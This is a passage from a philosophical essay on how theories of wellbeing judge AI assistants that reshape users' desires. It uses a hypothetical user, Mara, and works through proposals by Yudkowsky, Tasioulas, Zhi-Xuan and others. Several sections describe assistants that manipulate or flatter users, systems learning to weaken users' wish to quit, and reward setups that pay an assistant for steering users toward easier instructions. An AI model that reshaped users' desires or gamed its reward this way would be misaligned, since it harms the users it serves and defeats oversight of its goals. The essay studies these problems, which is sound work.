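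Unlike the tests of kind and origin, which can only exclude Mara's love of the feed, counting her desires about her desires can also restore the ones she has lost. She may wish she still cared about her novel. If we count the desires she wants to have, at the strengths she wants them to have, we get her original numbers back and her evenings on the feed score −12.

But Heathwood objects that a theory restricted to such desires excludes too much. Animals and some people with mental disabilities can't form desires about their desires, and people who live in the moment may never bother to, yet their lives can go well. It is also unclear why the higher desire should take priority. If Mara loves the feed very much and mildly wishes she didn't, a theory based on how strongly people want things seems to favour the feed.

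Parfit preferred a global theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole or some substantial part of it. On this view, a person who doesn't want to live as an addict gains nothing from thousands of injections, even if she wants each one. Some people have no global desires, so Heathwood mentions a version based on which whole life they would want if they had such desires. He also cites de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who question whether global desires should always prevail over local ones. For example, someone may have settled on a grand plan for their life at eighteen and now enjoy nearly everything except carrying it out.

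Both approaches can handle a system that leaves the higher desires alone, as Claude seems to have done with the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who regretted sending its messages. But Zinke points out that a powerful enough influencer can change the highest desires first. If Ann wants nobody to interfere with her dream of being a pop star, the influencer can remove her desire for non-interference and then the dream. If she also has desires about that desire, the influencer can start with the highest, and if the levels never end, it can change them all at once. By the time the dream is removed, she has no desire against losing it. The same applies to global desires, since an assistant that can make Mara love the feed may also be able to make her want a quiet, undemanding life.

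Zinke notes that this strategy fails for one kind of desire, the desire that nobody interfere with any of one's desires, including this one. It has no place in the hierarchy, and nobody can remove it without frustrating it. Zinke replies that satisfying all the person's other desires could outweigh the loss. The loss may also be brief, because on Heathwood's version of the theory a desire counts only while the person has it. A fast enough influencer would frustrate it for only a moment, and the person would gain 12 points every evening afterwards. We could give the desire absolute priority, but then it would matter for some reason other than its strength. Taken literally, the desire would also rule out the piano teacher.

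Even a company that only wants people to keep watching has a reason to change these higher desires, because users who wish they didn't love the feed are the ones most likely to delete it. A system that learns from which users stay could therefore come to weaken such wishes without anyone intending it, although none of the trials has shown this happening.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed idealised desires as the goal for a superintelligent machine. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky argues that the machine should instead act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and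 had grown up further together.

Yudkowsky's proposal goes beyond Harsanyi's true preferences because the machine also extrapolates people's wish to be better and their influence on one another. In his example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he is rationalising hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the idea if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated desires do not include killing Steve.

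Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with such a prediction. *Spread* is unpredictability about what the person would come to want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't go further on someone else's behalf than that person would readily agree to, because we are bad at the prediction and too eager to run other people's lives. He thinks a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess, when spread and muddle are too great.

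The machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This caution would suit the original Mara. An assistant would have enough reason to hold back if it predicted that she would regret losing interest in her friends, but it couldn't push her into writing just because it predicted that she would love being a novelist.

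The proposal is less helpful once the assistant has changed Mara's desires. Yudkowsky expects the extrapolation to leave out some social influences as not worth following, and gives the example of the most appealing trash-talk television show. But what it leaves out depends on what people would want left out. If the machine starts from Mara's changed desires, it may find that she would want her love of the feed included. It could examine her history, as it does with Fred's hatred, but it would still need a reason to favor her earlier desires over her current ones.

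According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) defended the approach as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine, but listed parts of it that remained underspecified. Wei Dai, a critic of the proposal, imagined a villain who makes vast numbers of copies of himself so that the machine will extrapolate them all. Changing the desires of people who already exist would be a less conspicuous way to tamper with what the machine extrapolates from.

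Gwern suggests that Sobel's objections to full information may also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. A commenter replies that asking idealised people which ethical theory to follow is different from defining a good life by their verdict on it. That seems right, so the proposal could survive even if idealised desire theories of wellbeing fail. But it still depends on facts about what people would want, so it faces the same problems about order and starting points.

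### What we would need to know about Mara

Our best hope of getting a verdict on Mara from informed desires is that it doesn't matter which Mara we inform. Suppose the original Mara learns how solitary writing is. Her desire to write the novel falls to 5 and her desire to see her friends rises to 8, while her desire for the feed stays at 2. Suppose the reshaped Mara assumed that her friends were tired of her. When she learns that they miss her, her desire to see them rises to 5 and her desire for the feed falls to 4, while her desire to write the novel stays at 1.

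| | Original Mara, informed | Reshaped Mara, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with friends | 8 − 5 − 2 = +1 | 5 − 1 − 4 = 0 |
| Evenings with the feed | 2 − 5 − 8 = −11 | 4 − 1 − 5 = −2 |

Both prefer evenings with friends, so help was better for her than reshaping. Each makes her own comparison, so we don't have to decide which has more authority or put their numbers on one scale.

To know whether the real case is like this, we would need to find out what the reshaped Mara believes about her friends, the feed and the assistant, and which of those beliefs are false. We would then have to see what she wants after learning the truth from several sources and spending time away from the app. It is harder to find out what the original Mara would want, because the assistant has already changed her. Old diaries and friends' memories would show what she wanted, but we would have to infer how information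 would have changed it. A company could make this easier by recording what its users care about before they start, as long as someone outside the company keeps the record.

The reshaped Mara may have no false beliefs to correct. She may know that her friends miss her and how the assistant works, and still have desires of 10, 1 and 1 after a summer without the feed. In that case, informing her doesn't resolve her disagreement with the original Mara, and an idealised desire theorist still needs a reason to side with one of them.

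## Measuring wellbeing by something other than desire

If the original Mara and the reshaped Mara still disagree after each has learned the facts, we can't determine from their desires alone which evenings are better for her. We could measure her wellbeing by something else, such as how much she enjoys her life or whether she has friends. But a system that can change people might inflate the new measure as easily as the old one, so the worry about the reshaping assistant may apply here too.

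It could do so in two ways. It might really change what we are measuring, for instance by making Mara enjoy the feed more. If we still think she is no better off, the theory behind the measure gives the wrong result. Or it might get her to report more enjoyment than she feels, in which case the theory may be correct but we can no longer rely on her reports as evidence.

### Pleasure

A utilitarian who stops measuring wellbeing by desire can measure it by pleasure instead, as Singer did. Hedonism handles some of the earlier cases well. The injections in Parfit's drug case aren't pleasant, so on this view they do the addict no good. If an assistant strengthens Mara's desire for the feed and changes nothing else, her wellbeing stays the same.

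But an assistant might also change what she enjoys. Suppose an evening with her friends gives her 7 units of pleasure and an evening on the feed gives her 3. An assistant that gets her out to see her friends raises her score by 4, but one that altered her so that the feed gave her 9 would raise it more. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives a blunter example, in which a government puts a happiness drug in the water supply. He uses it against every theory that identifies wellbeing with an end state, whether pleasure or satisfied preferences, because someone else can produce that state in a person who does nothing.

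Nozick's experience machine, the more famous objection to hedonism, gives people false surroundings, whereas the drug changes the people themselves. Desire theorists can object that the machine doesn't give people what they wanted, but they lose that objection if a system first makes people want to spend their lives in the machine. Hedonists have no objection in any of these cases, provided the pleasure lasts.

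Hedonists can reply that we don't imagine the cases as described. We picture the machine breaking down, or a drugged population neglecting its children, and we distrust any government that would do such a thing. That reply has some force, as it did for Zinke's machine. But it doesn't help someone who became a hedonist because she thought the reshaping assistant was bad for Mara, since the assistant can get the same approval by altering Mara's enjoyment instead of her desires.

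Pleasure may still be harder to inflate in practice. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm chatbots more engaging, but this advantage shrank over the month while the wish for AI companionship grew. That is one trial, but it suggests that making people want a product is easier than keeping them enjoying it. Pleasure is laborious to measure, however. In a standard method that Plant describes in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, people spend about 40 minutes dividing the previous day into episodes and scoring each one. A company will be tempted to use a quicker measure, such as a rating at the end of a conversation, which a flattering chatbot can raise without making anyone's day more pleasant.

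### Life satisfaction

According to life satisfaction theories, a person's wellbeing is her own judgement of how her life is going overall. Researchers usually ask people for a number from 0 to 10, and they answer in half a minute or less. Plant illustrates the theory's appeal with a struggling artist who is poor and miserable but thinks her life is going better than it would if she became an accountant. A life satisfaction theorist can accept her judgement, which a hedonist has to reject.

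Plant thinks this is also what is wrong with the theory, because if your judgement settles how well your life is going, you can make it go perfectly by judging that it does. He calls this "automaximisation". Sumner's requirement that the judgement be informed and autonomous doesn't prevent it, because you could freely choose to be completely satisfied with your life for any reason, such as two being a prime number, and be fully informed about that reason. Plant says he has decided to judge that his own life is going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true.

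The objection seems too quick when applied to people who try this on themselves, because a defender can require that the judgement be sincere. Most of us can't change a sincere judgement at will, and someone who rates her life 10 out of 10 because two is prime probably doesn't believe it is going well.

An AI system makes the objection much stronger, because Mara wouldn't have to decide anything. Suppose an assistant reminds her each evening of one pleasant moment from the day and tells her about someone whose life is harder. After a year she sincerely rates her life at 9 instead of 5, though her evenings haven't changed. Everything the assistant told her was true, so her judgement is informed. The defender can then appeal only to the autonomy requirement, which again means sorting acceptable from unacceptable influences on a person's standards.

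Plant draws a similar conclusion for governments. If life satisfaction were all that mattered, they could encourage people to think better of their lives instead of doing the slow work of making them richer or healthier. He also argues that the life satisfaction theory is the same as Parfit's global desire theory, because the only way to judge your life as a whole is to compare it with the life you want. If he is right, that would explain why a system that can change desires can also raise life satisfaction.

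The surveys are still useful. Plant thinks they are valuable evidence whatever wellbeing turns out to be, because people whose lives go well by other standards tend to be satisfied with their lives. But this correlation holds only while nobody is trying to change people's answers directly.

### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

Objective-list theorists avoid this problem by naming goods that don't consist in a person's attitude to her own life. Suppose the list contains friendship, knowledge and achievement. The helpful assistant gives Mara more friendship. The reshaping assistant gives her none of the three, whether her desire for the feed has a strength of 2 or 10. The list also distinguishes the piano pupil from the girl with the slot machine app, even though their desires matched exactly in strength and timing, because only playing music is an achievement. And it sensibly implies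 that if the 50 videos are worth watching, they are worth watching whether a friend or a recommender picked them for Mara.

To raise a score of this kind, a system has to get Mara to learn or do something. Changing her attitudes alone can't easily raise the score, though it can lower it, since friendship requires caring about one's friends.

However, an objective list can justify a different kind of reshaping. Suppose an assistant makes Mara so driven that she writes five novels, loses all interest in rest and never again watches anything silly, although she would have hated the idea beforehand. A utilitarian who gives achievement enough weight must approve. The utilitarian can add autonomy to the list, but then has to decide how much it counts against five novels. An objective list therefore protects Mara less from assistants that would improve her than from those that would waste her time.

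The evidence about friendship can also be misleading. Researchers often measure friendship by asking people how many friends they have. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots seemed more like friends to their users. Users who counted the chatbot in such a survey would get a higher friendship score, though most list theorists would say a chatbot can't be a friend. Researchers could guard against this by asking about particular people, or by asking the friends themselves.

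### Tasioulas against Russell

Tasioulas's essay applies a view of this kind to AI and is the fullest philosophical attack on Russell's use of preferences. He reads Russell as assuming that the right act is whatever maximises the fulfilment of human preferences. Tasioulas thinks this assumption appeals to computer scientists because it turns ethics into prediction and optimisation, which they are good at.

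Tasioulas objects that adding up preferences can override people's rights. If enough Romans want to watch Christians being fed to lions, their preferences will outweigh those of the few Christians. He also argues that many preferences reflect racism or sexism, rest on false information, or are adaptations to oppression. We therefore have to ask what our preferences should be, and he complains that Russell gets to this question only in the last few pages of *Human Compatible*. He thinks the same focus on satisfying preferences is common in government and business, where people use wealth as a measurable substitute and neglect goods that markets supply badly, such as access to justice.

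The lions objection counts against adding up wellbeing in general, so hedonists face it too, as does anyone who maximises the goods on a list. Tasioulas acknowledges that some philosophers defend repaired versions of preference utilitarianism. Harsanyi's version, for instance, corrects preferences for ignorance and excludes malicious ones. Tasioulas's essay is about AI, but it says little about AI changing what people want and mentions manipulation only as a danger to privacy, basic liberties and democratic participation. The argument from changeable desires is therefore an addition to his case, and he didn't design his alternative to meet it.

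That alternative has three parts, which he calls pluralism, procedures and participation. Pluralism means that there are many values, including achievement, understanding, friendship and play in a person's own life, and justice and charity in how we treat others. These values have no common scale. Teaching may be a better career for someone than surgery, yet there may be no best career for her, only several that are no worse than one another. If he is right, there is no total for a machine to maximise or for the reshaping assistant to inflate. The assistant couldn't make up for Mara's lost friendships by supplying a vast amount of play. The drawback is that we can settle fewer comparisons. We might know that Mara's evenings with friends are better for her than the feed, but be unable to rank them against the novel.

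Tasioulas illustrates the value of procedures by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Patients mostly want the correct diagnosis and don't mind whether a machine produces it. A defendant sentenced by a machine loses something even if the machine is less biased than a judge, because fellow citizens no longer answer to one another for the decision. He adds that when several options are equally worth choosing, people express and develop their characters by choosing between them. Mara can therefore complain that the assistant made a choice that was hers to make, however her evenings turn out.

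Tasioulas's requirement of participation answers the happiness drug. He holds that successful engagement with valuable pursuits is at the core of wellbeing, so nobody can supply it to a passive recipient. He applies this to work and doubts that a basic income would compensate people who lose their jobs to automation, unless they can find the same fulfilment elsewhere, in art, friendship or religion. The requirement is less decisive in Mara's case, because she isn't passive like a drugged citizen. She may follow the feed closely, discuss it and post to it. Tasioulas can deny that she is flourishing only if he denies that the feed is a valuable pursuit, and that again depends on the list. If an assistant secretly altered her so that she threw herself into a choir, she would be fully engaged in something valuable, and only his point about procedures would count against the assistant.

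### Opportunities and human capacities

Sen and Nussbaum turned to capabilities partly because deprived people can learn to want little. Sen's standard example compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. They eat equally little, but the person fasting could eat, and that opportunity makes her better off. Sen leaves the choice of capabilities largely to public discussion, while Nussbaum proposes ten central ones, including bodily health, affiliation with others, play and practical reason.

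A system can't expand Mara's capabilities by changing what she wants, but doing so may not reduce them either. After the reshaping she is still free to phone her friends and still has a desk to write at, so on a simple reading she has lost no capabilities. The capability approach was built for people who lack options, whereas Mara has stopped caring about hers. A defender of the approach could reply that her options will shrink as her friends stop inviting her, or could appeal to practical reason, which for Nussbaum means being able to form a view of the good and reflect critically on one's plans. If the assistant has damaged that ability, Mara is worse off immediately. If it changed what she cares about but left her able to reflect, it is much harder to explain how she is worse off.

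If we count opportunities, we also have to decide which ones matter. A feed with a million videos gives Mara a million options, and unless we judge most of them nearly worthless, the company can raise her score by uploading more.

Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, are more concerned with what people do with their opportunities. They hold that people flourish by exercising distinctively human capacities, especially reason, sociability and communication, and that fulfilling preferences isn't an ultimate value. They want AI systems to be "intelligent tools" that help people use these capacities without taking over the activities that exercise them. An evening of argument with friends exercises all three capacities, while an evening on the feed exercises them only weakly, so on this view the evening with friends is better for Mara even if her desires change.

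The standard rests on human nature, which is much harder to change than a taste for videos, but not impossible. Ober and Tasioulas say that a being with an objectively different nature would fall under a different morality. A technology that altered people deeply enough might therefore change what counts as flourishing for them. Ober and Tasioulas reject such projects, including uploading ourselves or merging with machines. Still, once the change was complete, the standard for the new beings' wellbeing would apparently be their new nature.

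Sparks and Wright (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, compare an assistant that takes its idea of a rational person from economics with one that takes it from Aristotle. Ebenezer is obsessed with money and consistently prefers it to everything else, including his relationships. The economic assistant checks that he isn't confused and then helps him get richer. The Aristotelian assistant takes his real aim to be wealth, meaning the right amount of money, compatible with the other parts of a good life. Sherlock is an addict who keeps using a drug against his own better judgement. The economic assistant has to work out whether he truly prefers to quit, and if it decides he doesn't, it helps him accept his habit. The Aristotelian assistant takes his judgement to show his real aim and treats his drug use as weakness.

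Mara is like Sherlock when the assistant has made her love the feed but she still thinks she should be writing. Even an economic assistant might help her then, if it relied on what she says. After the more thorough change, she is like Ebenezer, consistent and content, and only the Aristotelian assistant has a reason to intervene.

Sparks and Wright admit that their assistant would be harder to build. It would have to observe what people choose and also judge how those things contribute to a good life, and nobody has yet developed formal methods for making that judgment.

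### Goods that are both worthwhile and wanted

A list theory may count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. Suppose that Mara had never liked company and an assistant filled her evenings with it because friendship is good for people. Plant quotes Railton's complaint that such a view would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Some philosophers therefore combine the two kinds of theory. Parfit suggested that pleasure and worthwhile activity may each have little value alone, and that what is good for someone is to be engaged in worthwhile activities and to want to be.

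On a mixed view, the reshaped Mara does badly either way, because she wants the feed, which isn't worth much, and hardly wants to see her friends, which would be worthwhile. The original Mara had something worthwhile that she also wanted when she was with her friends, and the assistant destroyed it. This is close to what many people think about the case.

Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, reaches a view of this sort from a case much like Zinke's. Minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates you any more, you have no reason to change anything, and you sink into lethargy. Forrester thinks this is arguably worse than the experience machine, because people who use the desire machine are pitiable for what they have become rather than for their circumstances.

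*The Desire Machine* considers whether a desire theorist could avoid the result by requiring new desires to grow coherently out of old ones. The desires the machine installs would fail this test. But so would most adults' desires, which hardly grew coherently out of what they wanted at five, and someone with no desires at all would pass easily. The test also shows at most that entering the machine would be irrational. It doesn't show that people inside are worse off, because they still have more satisfied desires.

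Forrester's own proposal is that desires, like other attitudes, can be fitting or unfitting. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and belief is fitting when it is true. He argues that a desire presents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object is desirable. A person's wellbeing is then the sum of her satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. Many desires from the machine get little weight, including the desire that every injustice happen exactly as it does. Forrester accepts that this view partly abandons the idea that a person's good depends only on her own attitudes.

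We can try the formula on Mara. Give her desires to write and to see her friends a full weight of 1, and give her desire for the feed a weight of *c*, somewhere between 0 and 1. Counting only satisfied desires, as Forrester does, help scores 6 and reshaping scores 10*c*, so help is better if *c* is below 0.6. But the result depends on leaving frustration out. If we subtract frustrated desires as well, we get:

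- Help: 6 − 8 − 2*c* = −2 − 2*c*
- Reshaping: 10*c* − 1 − 1 = 10*c* − 2

Reshaping now wins if the desire for the feed is at all fitting, and ties if it isn't. As with Heathwood's restriction to genuine attractions, the weights don't restore the desires the assistant weakened. A defender could repair this by counting it as a loss when someone fails to want what is worth wanting. That is in the spirit of the theory, since we also think something has gone wrong with a person who feels no fear of a real danger.

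Mixed views handle inflation better than the others do. To raise Mara's score, a system has to bring her to want worthwhile things that she has or can get, which is roughly what a good teacher does. Two loopholes remain. Forrester allows that what is fitting can vary with the individual, as dog food is desirable for a dog and not for its owner. If it varies with traits that an assistant can alter, the assistant may be able to make the feed fitting for Mara. A company could also choose the worthwhile thing that is cheapest to supply and lead Mara to love it. Chess against a computer, for example, is worthwhile and costs almost nothing. If the company turned her from novels and friends to chess, she would lose a good deal, and her mixed score might not reflect the loss.

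### Proposals to aim AI at flourishing

Several papers from 2026 propose that developers optimise for users' flourishing instead of their preferences. The proposals differ in what they would measure, and none includes evidence that it works.

In her Flourishing Value Theory, Ruan treats price and profit as partial signals of an AI system's value. She defines that value as the lasting difference the system makes to people's capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. She would report this as a profile with separate entries for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, and show who gains and who loses. In her main example, two firms install the same AI system, halve the working hours needed for each unit of output, and increase their profits. One dismisses staff quickly and monitors the rest, while the other shares the gains,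 shortens the working week and lets workers contest automated decisions. Her profile would distinguish between the two firms, which conventional accounts rank about equally.

Ruan also sets minimum standards that no gain elsewhere can offset. One covers agency, including freedom from manipulation and the ability to leave. The reshaping assistant would probably fail it however high Mara's other entries rose, so the minimum standard matters more in this case than the measurement. Applying it requires an account of manipulation, and existing accounts differ on recommenders. Ruan says that firms would learn to game her measures if they became targets, and recommends independent audits and rotating indicators. She hasn't tested the theory on any AI system. She proposes introducing AI in stages, with comparison groups that don't use it, and suggests that businesses run the first pilots.

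*Positive Alignment* (2026) is a paper by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that research on AI alignment has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can satisfy every safety rule and still flatter its users. They want systems that also support flourishing, as a doctor promotes health as well as treating disease. They expect pleasure, satisfied desires, lists of goods and the exercise of virtue all to matter to wellbeing, and don't choose between them.

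They would test how well the system reasons about moral problems, which doesn't directly measure how anyone's life is going. They also want long studies of whether users gain autonomy, skill and resilience or come to depend on the system. One measure is whether the system helps people finish a task while they build the skills to do it alone. The reshaping assistant fails by that measure, but the helpful assistant also does poorly, since Mara has learned nothing from having it do her chores. Most of us would think she is better off with her evenings free, so this can only be one measure among several.

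Because long studies are slow, Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest short-term signs of wellbeing, such as a user's immediate sense of autonomy, competence and connection with others. These look easy to inflate. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the flattering chatbot made people feel understood, and they moved towards it for advice. A developer who rewarded a system for users' sense of connection could end up training it to flatter them. Laukkonen and colleagues report no trial of their own, and they note that current evaluations, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly score a model's answers to single questions.

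Anderson and colleagues propose judging chatbots by delayed outcomes, which is more modest and easier to try. But both outcomes mentioned earlier, regret and progress towards a person's goals, depend on her attitudes, and a system that can change her goals can increase her progress by giving her easier ones. It would help to measure progress against the goals she had before she started using the system, though she would need some way to revise those goals if she changed her mind.

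Existing trials show why the choice of measure matters. Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots strengthened people's wish for AI companionship without detectably benefiting their emotional or social lives. If that wish is a real desire, a company that satisfies it scores well by the desire theory, but by most of the standards proposed in 2026 it has not yet made these people better off.

### Who writes the list

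Every standard that can criticise Mara's desires requires someone to decide what is good for her apart from getting what she wants, which raises the worry of paternalism. If Ebenezer has thought about his life and wants money, that seems to be his business, and a machine that withholds help for his own good treats him like a child. Sparks and Wright add a political version of the worry, taken from Rawls. On this version, reasonable people disagree about the good life because the questions are hard, so it is wrong to impose one group's answer on everyone.

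Sparks and Wright offer two main replies. The first is that an assistant could never learn about human virtue without paying attention to what people do and think, because only people have the feelings through which we recognise courage or compassion. This keeps human beings in general at the centre, but Sparks and Wright also say the assistant shouldn't treat the beliefs of obviously vicious or weak-willed people as a guide to what is good for them, so it may stop listening to Ebenezer in particular. The second reply is that nobody wants an assistant to help people harm themselves, so it must have some idea of their good. They concede that a much thinner idea might be enough. Following Mill, an assistant could defer to people except where they would harm others. That would respect Ebenezer, but it would also leave Mara on her feed, even though her desires have been reshaped.

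Ruan replies that relying on preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever shaped them. She would rather have value judgements in the open, where people can contest them, than hidden inside a company's product. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the desire theory is neutral. It doesn't show that any particular list is right, and Ruan accepts that governments, firms or majorities could capture the process of drawing one up.

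What is good for Mara is also a separate question from what anyone may do about it. Someone can believe that friendship is good for her whether or not she wants it, and also that nobody should push her into it. This position is harder for utilitarians to hold, because they think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. They can still oppose pushing her by adding autonomy to the list of things that are good for people, or by arguing that assistants with permission to improve people would mostly abuse it.

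Laukkonen and colleagues try to address the worry by letting users choose which kind of flourishing they authorise a system to pursue. Those who only want their instructions followed could choose that instead. They compare this to consulting a lawyer, whose judgement we rely on while keeping the final decision. The arrangement is attractive for a user whose desires are her own, but a system that can change what Mara wants can also change which kind of flourishing she authorises. The reshaped Mara might sincerely select "a relaxed life with good entertainment". The list was meant to stay the same when desires changed, which it can't do if users revise it to match their new desires.

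Setting the list by public discussion makes it harder to tamper with, because a company would have to change many people's minds instead of one person's, and others could see the result. A company might still succeed, because many participants would ask chatbots for help thinking about the question. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems shifted political opinions, though most of the effect later faded. The experiments didn't ask people what makes a life go well, so we can only guess how far those views would move. Repeated conversations with the same few systems might have a larger effect, or might just make everyone's views more alike.

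A community could settle its list of what is good for people before AI systems arrive, but it would then keep any mistakes in the list, much as a system that serves only a person's initial desires locks her into those desires. It seems better to let the list change slowly and to consider the views of people who use different AI systems or none.

Objective theorists keep one advantage. If everyone in Mara's town came to think friendship was overrated, a desire theorist who counts only present desires would have to agree that they lost little by giving it up. An objective-list theorist can say they are all mistaken. But if the objective-list theorist formed her list in conversation with the same neighbours and the same systems, she will find it hard to show that her view is more reliable than theirs.

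## Limiting influence on desires without a measure of wellbeing

Whether we use a desire theory, hedonism or a list of goods to judge Mara's life after the assistant has changed her, someone has to choose which desires or goods count. We could instead ask what an assistant may do to her. A lawyer, for example, mustn't lie to a client even if the client would end up happier, and we can find out whether the lawyer lied without knowing how well the client's life is going. If a similar rule could separate acceptable from unacceptable influence on desires, we might be able to protect Mara without deciding what is good for her.

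Such a rule also has to permit people who rightly change others' desires, such as the piano teacher or a therapist treating Owen, an invented man. Owen gambles every night and has asked the therapist to help him stop wanting to. If the therapy works, it will change his desires as deeply as the assistant changed Mara's.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that a system serving one person should meet the standards of its role instead of matching her preferences. They think developers already work this way without describing it that way. Raters who compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness are in effect applying a standard for assistants.

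For a general-purpose system, the standard is a good assistant. On their account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants. When she can't rank her options, it helps her understand them and doesn't take sides. It puts her values ahead of her passing requests, and lets those values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, but doesn't manipulate them. It also refuses to help her harm other people.

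The reshaping assistant clearly fails. Someone who hired a human assistant to handle her correspondence would be appalled if he made her lose interest in her friends. Roles also explain why other people may change someone's desires in ways an assistant may not. Parents send children to a piano teacher partly so that the children will come to care about music, and Owen went to a therapist because he wanted to change.

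But a role can itself be bad. A casino host who keeps guests gambling meets the standards of his trade. A company could call its product an "entertainment companion" and say that making people want more entertainment is part of the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want the people affected by AI systems to negotiate the standards, and they want developers to be able to justify those standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Where people haven't negotiated, developers can consider what those people would agree to. Laukkonen and colleagues adopt the idea but also want the public to discuss which capacities a system should cultivate in its users, which brings back the question of what is good for users.

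People with different values would probably find it easier to agree on rules of conduct than on a ranking of all outcomes. A woman who loves her friends and a man who loves his feed disagree about how to spend an evening, but both would like to keep the desires they have, or at least be asked before anyone changes them. The reshaped Mara might complain that such a rule would have denied her a love of the feed that she now treasures, but she has this complaint only because the assistant broke the rule.

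As with a publicly agreed list of goods, the agreement means less if AI systems have already influenced the people agreeing. Asking what they *would* agree to doesn't help until we decide which desires to imagine them with. The standard also relies on a distinction between acceptable change and manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how to draw it. Focusing on specific roles reduces the problem, since it is easier to say what a therapist may do to a patient than to define manipulation in general.

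### Refusing to compare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a way to remove one incentive to manipulate users. Suppose an assistant earns a reward *R*(*s*, *c*) at each step, where *s* is the state of the world and *c* is the context, such as the user's current instruction. If the assistant maximises its total reward over time, it gains by persuading users to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. They suggest that it should instead prefer one course of events to another only when the same contexts occur at the same times in both.

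We can extend this to desires. Given Mara's original desires, the assistant would rank evenings with friends (−4) above evenings on the feed (−12). Given her reshaped desires, it would rank the feed (+8) above friends (−10). But it would never compare the +8 with the −4, so it would gain nothing by reshaping her. Nobody has to decide which desires are better. A self that Mara might become also can't veto help for her as she is now, which did happen under Carroll and colleagues' criterion.

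However, an assistant with no preference between two histories of desire has no reason to avoid changing them either. If one way of handling Mara's correspondence happened to reduce her interest in her friends, the assistant wouldn't count that as a reason against handling it that way. Most real help also slightly changes what people want, so the assistant might rarely be able to rank helping above doing nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to build such incomplete preferences into systems at scale.

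### Values with their reasons attached

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value" to distinguish a person's values from her other motives. These models record the reasons behind choices and restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. Preferences recorded without reasons don't allow this distinction, and written principles can be too vague to settle particular cases. For example, an instruction to "be helpful" doesn't settle whether helping a student with a take-home exam means giving her the answers.

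They describe several possible restrictions. A value might have to be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. It might have to come from a practice people actually follow or a moral situation they have faced. It might have to prove useful to many people in many situations, or to improve on the value it replaces, for instance by correcting an oversight.

Their main example is a procedure by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a verdict, such as telling her what the Bible says. The interviewer asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, and they then mentioned things like whether she could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from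 one such value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people will accept the procedure, but they could accept it and still be wrong about which values are wiser.

If an interviewer asked the reshaped Mara what she pays attention to when she opens the feed, she might mention only an urge to see the next video. That wouldn't count as a value, and the assistant would have no reason to promote it. But she might instead say that she values ease and laughter, and not merely as means to something else. The question would then be whether moving from friendship and craft to ease and laughter made her wiser.

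Asking for reasons helps here. Owen can say what he overlooked when he gambled, such as his children waiting up for him. The assistant didn't correct any such oversight in Mara, so her change doesn't look like an improvement, even if she is glad of it. But a more skilful assistant could have given her a reason, perhaps a true one, such as that she was writing mainly to impress people. If Mara then thought she had grown wiser and her neighbours disagreed, we would have to choose between her view of how to live and theirs.

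Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and say that telling real help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation is an open problem. This problem affects their own economic proposal, in which an intermediary pays AI companies according to how well customers flourish by their own values. A company paid this way could earn more by giving its customers values that are cheaper to serve.

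### Five limits on how people change

Kanwal and Tran's proposal is the closest to something an engineer could test. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: immediate wants, goals that serve as means, long-term commitments that form her identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. In their model, these preferences and her beliefs change together as she uses a system. The system may use only methods that meet five constraints, but it still tries to raise an estimate of her wellbeing, so the approach still relies on a measure. The table applies the five constraints to Mara and Owen.

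| Demand | What to measure | Mara after reshaping | Owen after therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Conflict between layers of preference, added up over time | Passes if all layers now favour the feed | Passes if his urge to gamble fades |
| Endorsement | Dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by her final preferences | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Distance from how preferences would have developed under a baseline | Fails unless the limit is generous | Fails if the baseline is no treatment |
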